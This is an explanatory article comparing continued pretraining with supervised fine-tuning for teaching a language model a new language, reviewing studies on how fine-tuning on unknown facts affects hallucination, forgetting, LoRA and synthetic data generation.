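# Continued pretraining versus fine-tuning for teaching a language model a new language

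## What are continued pretraining and fine-tuning, and what does it mean to know a language?

Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are two ways of training an existing language model further, and developers use both to teach a model a language it handles badly. In continued pretraining, the model reads large amounts of ordinary text in the new language, such as news, books and web pages. In supervised fine-tuning, or "fine-tuning" for short, it trains on a much smaller set of example requests, each paired with the answer the model should give. Models need this extra training because the text they learn from is divided very unevenly among languages. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a family of Basque models, reports that English makes up 46% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and Basque 0.035%.

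### Models and their training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words in English and more often fragments of words in other languages. Basque builds long words out of many parts. Etxaniz and colleagues started from Llama 2, a mainly English model from Meta, and the 1.22 billion words of Basque they collected came to 4.17 billion of its tokens, more than three per word. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine this computation, and "7B" in a model's name means that it has seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text get higher probabilities.

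Pretraining is the first and by far the longest round of training. Meta's *Methods for adapting large language models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 was pretrained on two trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests, and most of that further training is usually in English.

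*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the base and chat versions of the 7B Llama 2. On tests of understanding and knowledge, the base model averaged 63.9 and the chat version 63.4. On MT-Bench, where another model grades answers to open-ended requests out of ten, the base model scored 1.2 and the chat version 6.6. So the chat version's extra training barely changed measured knowledge but greatly changed how the model responded. It also lowered the average on multilingual tests from 62.0 to 55.2.

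### The training losses

Training needs a number for how badly the model is predicting, and that number is the loss. For pretraining, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how models can go on learning, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretraining}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, and $P$ is the probability the model assigned to that token given all the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Continued pretraining applies the same loss to new text.

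In fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, and the loss covers the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The two formulas are closer than they look. Join prompt and answer into a single text, and let $m_t$ be a switch that is 1 where a token counts towards the loss and 0 where it does not:

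$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The pretraining loss counts the model's prediction of every token, while the fine-tuning loss counts only its predictions of the tokens in the answer. The model still reads the prompt during fine-tuning, and the prompt shapes its prediction of the answer. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes the fine-tuning loss by multiplying each token's term by 1 if the token is in the answer and by 0 otherwise. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) likewise describes the fine-tuning of an Arabic model as the pretraining objective with the prompt masked out.

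*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers usually mask the prompt because an assistant has to answer questions but doesn't need to predict them. Developers can drop this convention. When Shi and colleagues included the prompt in the training loss, the average score of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on about 3,000 examples rose from 46.6 to 49.0 across 18 language tasks. The change helped most where prompts were long and answers short, or where there were few examples.

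A fact used in *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) shows what the mask does. The paper took it from a Wikipedia article about a heat wave in Southeast Asia. In an article, it might read, "The heat index hit 53 °C in Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April 2024." As a fine-tuning example, it becomes the question "How high did the heat index go in Iba on 28 April 2024?" with the answer "53 °C". In the article, every token counts toward the loss, including "index" after "heat" and "Philippines" after "in the", so only a small part of the loss concerns the number. In the fine-tuning example, the mask excludes the question, so the whole loss concerns the number.

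Word order matters too, because the model predicts from left to right. In the article sentence, "53" comes before "Iba", so the model learns to predict the place from the number. A user will give the place and ask for the number. Zhao and colleagues connect some failures of this kind with the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail when given B and asked for A. An article that also put the place before the number would train the model in the direction the user needs, even if it contained no questions.

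Translation data can also go into either format. *Salute the Classic* (2024) shows one German sentence and its English translation in both. For continued pretraining, the two sentences follow each other, each with a language tag. For fine-tuning, an instruction to translate comes before the German, and the English is the response. Because fine-tuning usually masks the prompt, the German counts toward the loss only in continued pretraining.

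### How the methods differ in practice

Most of the practical difference therefore lies in the data and the settings. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant of the same name, built by fine-tuning a 65B base model on very little data. It is a useful contrast with the Basque project.

| | Latxa (continued pretraining) | LIMA (fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4.3 million Basque documents, plus some English | 1,000 prompts with answers |
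| Size | about 5 billion tokens | about 750,000 tokens |
| Variety | newspapers, Wikipedia, books, web pages | forum answers, how-to articles, examples written by hand |
| Passes over the data | about 2 | 15 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Latxa's training covered roughly 900 times as many tokens as LIMA's, counting repeats. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, can also differ widely. *Salute the Classic* lists 0.0003 for continued pretraining and 0.00002 for fine-tuning.

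LIMA is an extreme case, and most fine-tuning sets are larger. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared up to 20 billion tokens of program code with 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. Nor does size mark a firm boundary. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a fine-tuning set of about 25 billion tokens and 12 passes over it, far more than Latxa's entire training. (That model fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, so its recipe may not carry over.)

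Both methods change weights that hold what the model learned earlier, and neither loss rewards keeping it. A sharp drop in earlier abilities after training on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers counter it by limiting how much of the model can change, or by mixing in text like the earlier training data, which is called replay. Latxa's training data included English for this purpose.

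LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does the latter. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and learns a correction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \gamma AB$$

Continued pretraining typically changes every weight in the model. Fine-tuning may do so too, but it often trains only a small share of them, which Meta puts at 1–6%. One such method, LoRA, keeps a $d \times k$ weight matrix fixed and adds $\gamma AB$ to it, where $A$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $B$ is $r \times k$, $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor, and the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA at its usual ranks learned less of the new material than models with all their weights trained, but also forgot less of the old.

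Papers use these terms loosely. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) calls further training on plain text "unsupervised fine-tuning". Zhao and colleagues use "finetuning" for training on whole Wikipedia articles. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses "finetune" for continuing a multilingual model's pretraining on one language. "Full fine-tuning" often means only that training can change every weight, whatever the data. A claim that "fine-tuning cannot teach facts" may therefore rest on an experiment that used plain articles and no questions. Readers can tell the two methods apart by the training data, which is plain text in continued pretraining and prompts with answers in supervised fine-tuning.

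### Knowing a language

Saying that a model knows Basque or Igbo can mean that it writes the language fluently, understands what it reads, knows the facts a speaker would expect it to know, or does what people ask of it in that language. Each of these abilities needs its own kind of test.

Native speakers are the best judges of fluent writing. In *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (2025), three native speakers per language rated outputs in Cantonese, Japanese and Turkish from 1 to 5, with separate marks for fluency, accuracy and cultural fit. For languages with very little digital text, a cruder but useful check is to count the generated words that don't belong to the target language. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) found that, with a plain prompt, these made up under 3% of words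 for medium-resource languages and 84% for Hitu, a language of Indonesia. Exam questions can test a related ability, explicit knowledge of grammar, vocabulary and spelling. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) has 135 such questions for Kiswahili, based on what Kenyan schools teach young readers.

Perplexity is an easily computed proxy for how well a model knows a language. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on text that the model did not train on, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is useful for tracking one model's improvement during training, but it can mislead when used to compare languages. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 100. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 100. If the word is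 split into two tokens with probability 1 in 10 each, its perplexity is 10, even though the model is equally unsure of the word. Longpre and colleagues used a loss that corrects for this. Perplexity is also a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between the two for LIMA, and chose among saved versions of the model by hand.

Comprehension tests give the model a passage and questions about it. The passage contains the answers, so outside knowledge should matter little. One common test is Belebele, which has multiple-choice questions in 122 language variants.

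Tests of factual knowledge don't give the model a passage to read. It is useful for these tests to separate general knowledge, which a model could have picked up in English, from local knowledge about the places, people and customs of the language's speakers. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), annotators label a question local if answering it depends on knowing the locale's history, laws, food, festivals and the like. Even with general knowledge, a model may hold a fact in English and fail to produce it in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all mention of certain entities from the Persian text used for continued pretraining, then asked about them in Persian. The model scored 39.9% on the study's measure of transfer, against a floor of 26.0%, so some of what it had learned in English transferred, but most did not.

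To test instruction-following, people or other models compare answers to open-ended requests. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) tests Norwegian models on rewriting and summarizing and reports how often each beats a fixed baseline. It measures fluency and reading comprehension separately.

A model can be better than another at one of these abilities and worse at the others. The 70B Latxa model scored 60.7% on questions from official Basque proficiency exams, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest commercial models, at 56.7%. But GPT-4 Turbo did better on Basque trivia (73.1% to 62.5%) and reading comprehension (75.9% to 50.6%), presumably because of what it had learned in other languages.

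The format of a test can also mislead. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to eight models as multiple choice and, for a sample, as requests for a short explanation. Human judges found the explanations badly lacking in cultural knowledge even in English. Switching to Igbo mainly reduced the quality of the language, and for most models it did not make the cultural knowledge significantly worse. The multiple-choice scores alone would suggest that Llama 3.3 70B knows the culture but lacks the language, since it picked the right option 99.0% of the time in English and 46.1% in Igbo. A high multiple-choice score on local facts is therefore weak evidence that a model knows them.

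### What is in dispute

According to Zhou and colleagues' Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training, including fine-tuning, teaches it which style and format to use. As evidence, they fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 examples, and people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this view dominant. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) conclude that fine-tuning is "a poor vehicle for injecting new knowledge" and that continued pretraining, or letting the model look things up, suits the purpose better. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models were slow to learn new facts from fine-tuning examples, and that once they had learned them, they made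 up more answers to other questions.

The hypothesis is hard to state precisely because "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed definition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) recasts it as a claim about how much information must be added to a pretrained model, measured by the length of the shortest program that brings the model to a good score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. This supports the hypothesis for tasks that pretraining covered well. It is much weaker evidence about a language that barely appeared in the pretraining text, since the model may have learned little of it.

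Others argue that fine-tuning can add knowledge if the data are suitable. Zhao and colleagues call the line between teaching a style and teaching facts "a distinction without a difference", and found that training on questions and answers taught facts much better than training on articles. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) acknowledges that standard fine-tuning falls short, but reports markedly better results with question-answer data that the model itself generates. The loss formula that fine-tuning shares with continued pretraining also supports this view, because nothing in it prevents the weights from storing a new fact.

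The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Becker and colleagues argue largely that a model needs to be trained on a fact many times and that fine-tuning sets are small. This is an objection to how people usually fine-tune, and it would be much weaker if the fine-tuning set were as large and varied as a pretraining corpus. A fair test has to train both methods on the same facts, in the same amount and variety of text.

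## Can fine-tuning teach a model facts it did not already know?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, at least well enough for it to answer the questions it trained on. But the model learns them slowly, and the training can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. The central experiment, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), mixed known and unknown facts in the training data in controlled proportions. Later studies found the same result in other models but disagree about its cause and about how much of the damage developers can avoid.

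### Grading what a model knows

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google base model, and short English questions generated from the Wikidata database. The questions were closed-book, so the model had to answer from memory. Before training, the researchers had to find out which answers the model already knew.

The researchers put four solved examples of the same kind before each question to show the model the right answer format, and repeated this with ten random sets of examples. For each set, they collected one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers in which it picks partly at random. This gave them 170 answers per question, which they sorted into four grades.

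| Grade | 10 greedy answers | 160 random answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
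| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The method makes some mistakes because it accepts only answers that match the expected wording. When the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong, ten differed from the expected answer only in wording or specificity. The Unknown grade is still reliable, since models fine-tuned on other facts answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Other researchers have since adopted the grades, sometimes in simpler form. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), for example, uses three grades.

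### What happened when the model trained on unknown facts

The researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights on 6,142 questions and answers covering 12 relations, such as where a place is or whom a person married. They varied the share of Unknown facts and kept the total fixed. The test questions were about other people and places, so the training data could not supply the answers. A lower test score therefore meant the model had got worse at producing facts it already had. The researchers call these errors hallucinations and don't try to settle whether the model has lost the fact or just fails to retrieve it.

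Each model trained for 50 passes over the data, by which point it answered every training question correctly. The researchers also recorded the score at "early stopping", the pass where accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, usually between the fifth and the tenth. These are the results for training sets made of a single grade, and for one with the grades in their natural proportions:

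| Training facts | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

The model trained only on Unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at early stopping. By the end of training, it got more than four in ten of them wrong. It had clearly learned how to answer questions by early stopping, so the later drop came from losing access to facts.

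MaybeKnown facts made the best training set. Training on them instead of HighlyKnown facts raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% at early stopping. Fine-tuning thus made the model better at producing facts it could previously produce only some of the time.

In the mixed training sets, the model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As a control, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. At early stopping this made almost no difference, because the model had barely learned those examples. After 50 passes, the models trained without them did much better than the models trained with them, and long training on known facts alone did little harm.

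### The regression

To estimate how much each kind of fact helps or hurts, the researchers fitted a straight-line formula to the scores after every pass:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ is the fraction of the whole training set made up of Known facts that the model has learned so far. $U$ is the same fraction for Unknown facts. Learning Known facts is associated with higher test accuracy, and learning Unknown facts with lower accuracy, by about the same amount.

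Suppose a training set has 500 known and 500 Unknown facts. Early on, the model has learned 450 of the known facts and 50 of the Unknown ones, so $K$ is 0.45 and $U$ is 0.05. The formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or 39.8%. Once the model has learned all 1,000 facts, $K$ and $U$ are both 0.5, and the formula gives 36.4%. Learning the last 50 known facts raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but learning the last 450 Unknown facts lowered it by 3.7. In the study's run with equal numbers of known and Unknown facts, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

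The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86), but this close fit doesn't by itself show that the new facts cause the harm. Many of the data points are successive passes of the same training runs, and the model has nearly always learned more Unknown facts by a later pass, so the formula can't separate the effect of those facts from the effect of longer training. The control without Unknown examples does separate them, so it is better evidence that the facts are the cause.

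Learning unfamiliar facts, such as where a place is, also made the model somewhat worse at seven relations that did not appear in the training data, such as who founded a company. Accuracy on these relations fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the relations in the training data, and the coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0.

### Why old facts suffer

Gekhman and colleagues suggest a behavioral cause. Training a model on answers it has no basis for may teach it to answer without a basis. Later work has looked at how the network stores facts.

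Transformers alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, for instance from a person's name to the position where the model has to state that person's birthplace. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to work partly as a lookup table that links a name to associated facts.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They then trained it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred updates, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Learning the new facts took much longer training. Replaying biographies of the original people helped the model recover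 but did not stop the early collapse.

Attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, which suggests that the damage was in the feed-forward layers. A tiny network without attention, trained to link random keys to random values, behaved similarly. Zucchet and colleagues infer that storing new associations corrupts existing ones. Training on people who had appeared only rarely in the model's earlier training data did not cause a collapse, and it raised accuracy on that group from 50% to nearly 70%.

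The new data were plain biographies with no questions, so the experiment is a small case of continued pretraining, although the paper calls it fine-tuning. The question-and-answer format therefore can't be the only cause of the damage.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and got the same effect. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested on other HighlyKnown facts. For the 1.5B model, they also tried training only some of the layers:

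| What they trained | Unknown training facts learned | Other known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Training each type of layer separately gave results that fit the lookup-table account. Training only the feed-forward layers reproduced both the learning and the damage, while training only the attention layers taught the model how to answer but added almost no facts and did little harm.

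Kaplan and colleagues then compared three possible causes. If the model is learning to guess, any unknown fact should do harm. If it is running out of capacity, the harm should grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the harm should depend on how closely the new names resemble names the model has already learned.

Researchers taught a model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on facts it already knew by 39 points, while learning places with codes lowered it by at most 4 points, regardless of how many there were. With 10,000 places, the drop in accuracy grew steadily as the names became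 more realistic, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for fully realistic names.

A simple model of the lookup table shows why resemblance matters. Each name has an internal vector $k$, and each possible answer has a vector $u$. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ to an old question by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_{\text{new}} - \bar{u})\big)\,\big(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}\big)$$

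where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_{\text{new}}$ is the vector of the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two names are to the model. Suppose that the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. Its vector is close to Milan's, so the same update also raises the score of "Greece" as the answer for Milan. Enough such updates can push "Greece" above "Italy". A code has little in common with Milan, so the last factor is small and Milan's answer barely moves. The model is highly simplified, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which conditions do more harm, without trying to predict how much.

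These results count against the simplest behavioral explanation, because training on the codes also taught the model to give answers it had no basis for. They don't rule out a version in which the model learns to guess only when a question looks like the ones it trained on, since a question about "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks very little like one about Milan.

### Which new facts do the most harm

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first used continued pretraining to teach a 1.5B Qwen model the facts for 2,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. In some runs, they replaced all the fine-tuning facts of one type, such as birth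 years, with facts about the 1,000 people left out of continued pretraining.

Accuracy roughly halved on the type of fact the researchers had replaced. For birth years, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three types fell by a few points at most, probably because the training data still contained known examples of them. On real-world questions from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, depending on the type replaced.

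The concentration of new facts mattered more than their number. When the researchers replaced a small share of the birth years with unknown ones and kept the rest, the model did only slightly worse. When they used the same number of unknown birth years but removed the known ones, accuracy fell sharply. A small set of entirely unfamiliar facts can therefore do more damage than the same facts mixed with familiar ones of the same kind. Fine-tuning data about the local history of a small language community could easily be such a set.

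The harm also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. In one set of tests, Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year was odd. Accuracy fell by 25.6 points on the same kind of question, by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year was even, and by 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning in very different words.

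Dang and colleagues attribute much of the harm to attention. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name when producing the answer, and its accuracy fell. Penalizing changes in the attention layers' output reduced the damage. This seems to conflict with the stable attention that Zucchet and colleagues observed, but the experiments were very different. Zucchet and colleagues used a tiny model trained only on biographies and continued training it on biographies, while Dang and colleagues trained a general model to answer questions. The two accounts may also be compatible, since changes in feed-forward layers alter the input to later attention layers and can shift attention indirectly.

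Dang and colleagues found the same problem with continued pretraining when they joined the questions and answers into running text and trained on it. When the birth years in the text were new, accuracy on birth years fell modestly with their usual settings, from 65.5% to 56.0%. It fell from 41.9% to 1.9% when they updated the weights after every example instead of every 16, and from 81.7% to 13.0% when they used ten times as much data. They conclude that more updates cause more harm. If so, the length of continued pretraining is itself a risk, although their text was far narrower than what developers normally use.

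### Slow learning is not inability

In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a model learned new facts from short questions much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already knew, though after 50 passes it answered every training question correctly. Gekhman and colleagues take this to support the view that models get their facts mostly from pretraining and learn from fine-tuning how to use them. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the model learned new facts more slowly.

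Learning facts from plain text can also be slow. When Zucchet and colleagues trained models from scratch on biographies, the models' predictions reflected which birthplaces were common, but not who was born where, for a long early stretch of training. The length of this stretch grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Slow learning in fine-tuning therefore does not show that plain text would have been faster, and the 2024 study did not compare fine-tuning with continued pretraining.

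A bigger gap in the evidence is that each fact appeared in only one form of question, and the model was tested on the new facts with the same questions it was trained on. If it learned to answer "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", the results don't show whether it learned a usable fact or only how to complete that string.

Other studies have conflicting results. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on specialist material scored up to 80% on questions similar to its training data, but 0% on recalling newly introduced entities with uncommon names and on advanced reasoning questions. The model seems to have memorized wording without gaining much usable knowledge.

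The results in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) are more encouraging. Models first memorized 100 facts per relation by rote, then trained on some of those facts again, phrased as ordinary prompts. Afterwards they could retrieve the remaining memorized facts in response to prompts they had never seen, and some of this ability carried over from English prompts to other languages. Training with ten prompt wordings worked better than training with one. Facts memorized as bare strings can apparently become usable later, and the zero scores in the other study may be due more to how the model was trained than to a limit of fine-tuning. Training on paraphrased and synthetic text is worth trying as a remedy.

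The 2024 experiment was also entirely in English, a language its model knew well, which limits how far its results apply to teaching a new language. In Basque or Igbo, a fact the model knew from English would still be graded Unknown if the model couldn't read the question or write the answer. Fine-tuning on that fact might teach the model more about the language than about the fact, and there is no reason to assume the coefficient of −8.3 would apply. The finding that harm depends on shared wording suggests that questions in a new language might disturb English knowledge less, but Dang and colleagues did not test this.

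### Does the problem arise in ordinary fine-tuning?

Most fine-tuning data are longer and more varied than lists of Wikidata questions. Becker and colleagues tested the effect on 2,079 examples from a set of real English requests and answers. They broke the answers into individual claims, checked which ones a 4B Qwen base model could recall, and rewrote the answers so that the model could recall all, half or none of the checkable claims. They then had the fine-tuned models write 500 short biographies.

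| Known claims in training answers | Claims supported by evidence | Total supported claims | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training only on known claims made the biographies more reliable, but largely because the model declined to write many of them. The biographies also contained fewer correct facts in total. The harm did not rise linearly with the share of unknown claims. Training on answers with half their claims unknown did about as much damage as training on answers with all their claims unknown, so the linear formula from the 2024 study may not apply to longer answers.

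The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), the closed-book accuracy of Llama 3 models peaked with 240 training examples and often fell with more. At 1,920 examples, accuracy depended heavily on how well the models already knew the facts.

### Avoiding the damage

The simplest remedies avoid teaching the new facts. Developers can stop training early, delete the Unknown examples, or, as Gekhman and colleagues tried, replace the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". In the half-and-half training set, this replacement raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8% at early stopping, and accuracy was still 61.8% after 50 passes. But at early stopping the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of the whole test right, compared with 43% without the replacement.

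Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, tried to teach models unknown facts in stages. They fine-tuned a 7B Qwen2 model on its MaybeKnown facts and then graded all the facts again, expecting some harder ones to have moved into a better-known category. In the second stage, they trained on the facts now graded MaybeKnown and replayed 20% of the HighlyKnown facts. Test accuracy rose from 29.9% before training to 33.0% after the first stage and 33.8% after the second. For LLaMA3, the figures were 31.6%, 39.2% and 39.6%. Further rounds with Qwen2 brought no more improvement.

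The paper's headline result is a 24% increase in the knowledge acquired, measured by facts newly graded HighlyKnown. The first stage produced 15,533 of these and the second added 3,732. The model had already half known most of them. Of the 71,855 facts that began as Unknown, 97% were still in the bottom two grades after the first stage. Some of the apparent progress was chance. Fine-tuning moved 6,821 facts from the bottom two grades to MaybeKnown, but 5,285 facts made the same move when Li and colleagues graded the untrained model twice. Staged training seems to work well for making shaky knowledge reliable but poorly for adding facts that the model lacks.

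Two other methods teach the model new facts while trying to protect the old ones. In one, Dang and colleagues saved a batch of known facts for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data together worked less well. The method helped even with types of fact that the final batch did not cover, so it did more than refresh the facts in that batch.

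Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a copy, and then trained on the full mixture with a penalty for moving its predictions away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Standard ways of limiting changes to the weights, including LoRA, worked much less well. Self-distillation also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where it cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the answers worse.

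The result from Kaplan and colleagues is the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can add facts without much damage to the model's knowledge of old ones. However, they tested the new facts only on the training questions, so it is unclear whether the model could use those facts anywhere else.

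## Does the difference lie in the training method or in the amount and variety of text?

For factual knowledge, the difference lies mostly in the amount and variety of text. In both continued pretraining and fine-tuning, a model learns the facts in a small set of documents much better when it trains on many varied accounts of those facts. Repeating the original documents helps little. Questions and answers are an efficient kind of training text, partly because the tests also consist of questions.

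Continued pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to compare because they usually differ in the amount of text, the number of phrasings of each fact, the format, and the share of weights trained. No experiment separates all four, but several hold some of them fixed.

### Repeating and paraphrasing documents

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* trained three 7B models for up to five passes over Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' original training data ended. It tested them on 910 four-option multiple-choice questions and compared this training with retrieval, in which software searches a document collection and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt.

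| Model | No training | Articles | Articles with ten paraphrases | Retrieval, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on the articles barely improved Mistral's accuracy and pushed Llama 2's below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding paraphrases helped all three models, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. The training loss dropped sharply after each pass, which suggests that the models were memorizing the wording. The researchers hypothesized that a model learns a new fact only if the training text repeats it in many different ways.

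Retrieval has a built-in advantage here because a model with the right passage in its prompt only has to read it. The paraphrases also increased the amount of text about tenfold, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount.

### Synthetic continued pretraining

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, took the idea much further. They started with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, and expanded them with a method called EntiGraph:

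1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists its important people, places, concepts and other entities.
2. The same model receives the document again with two or three entities from the list, and writes about how they relate to each other in that document.
3. Repeating this for every pair and many of the triples produces 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount.
4. Llama 3 8B makes two passes over the new text in ordinary continued pretraining, with general web text as replay in about a tenth of the batches.

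The variety comes from the many possible combinations of entities. A document with 40 entities has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and each one gives the writing model a different angle on the material. Paraphrasing the document 780 times would produce many near-duplicates.

The model answered 4,609 four-option questions about the documents from memory. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, above the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored without the documents. Each doubling of the text, measured in tokens, raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

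Training on the original documents made the model worse. Yang and colleagues chose the number of passes, four, by checking accuracy on separate questions, so further repetition would probably not have helped. They also tried paraphrasing the documents with three different prompts, but stopped at 38 million tokens because the results were already clearly worse than EntiGraph's at that size. This comparison is better evidence that variety matters, since the amount of text was the same.

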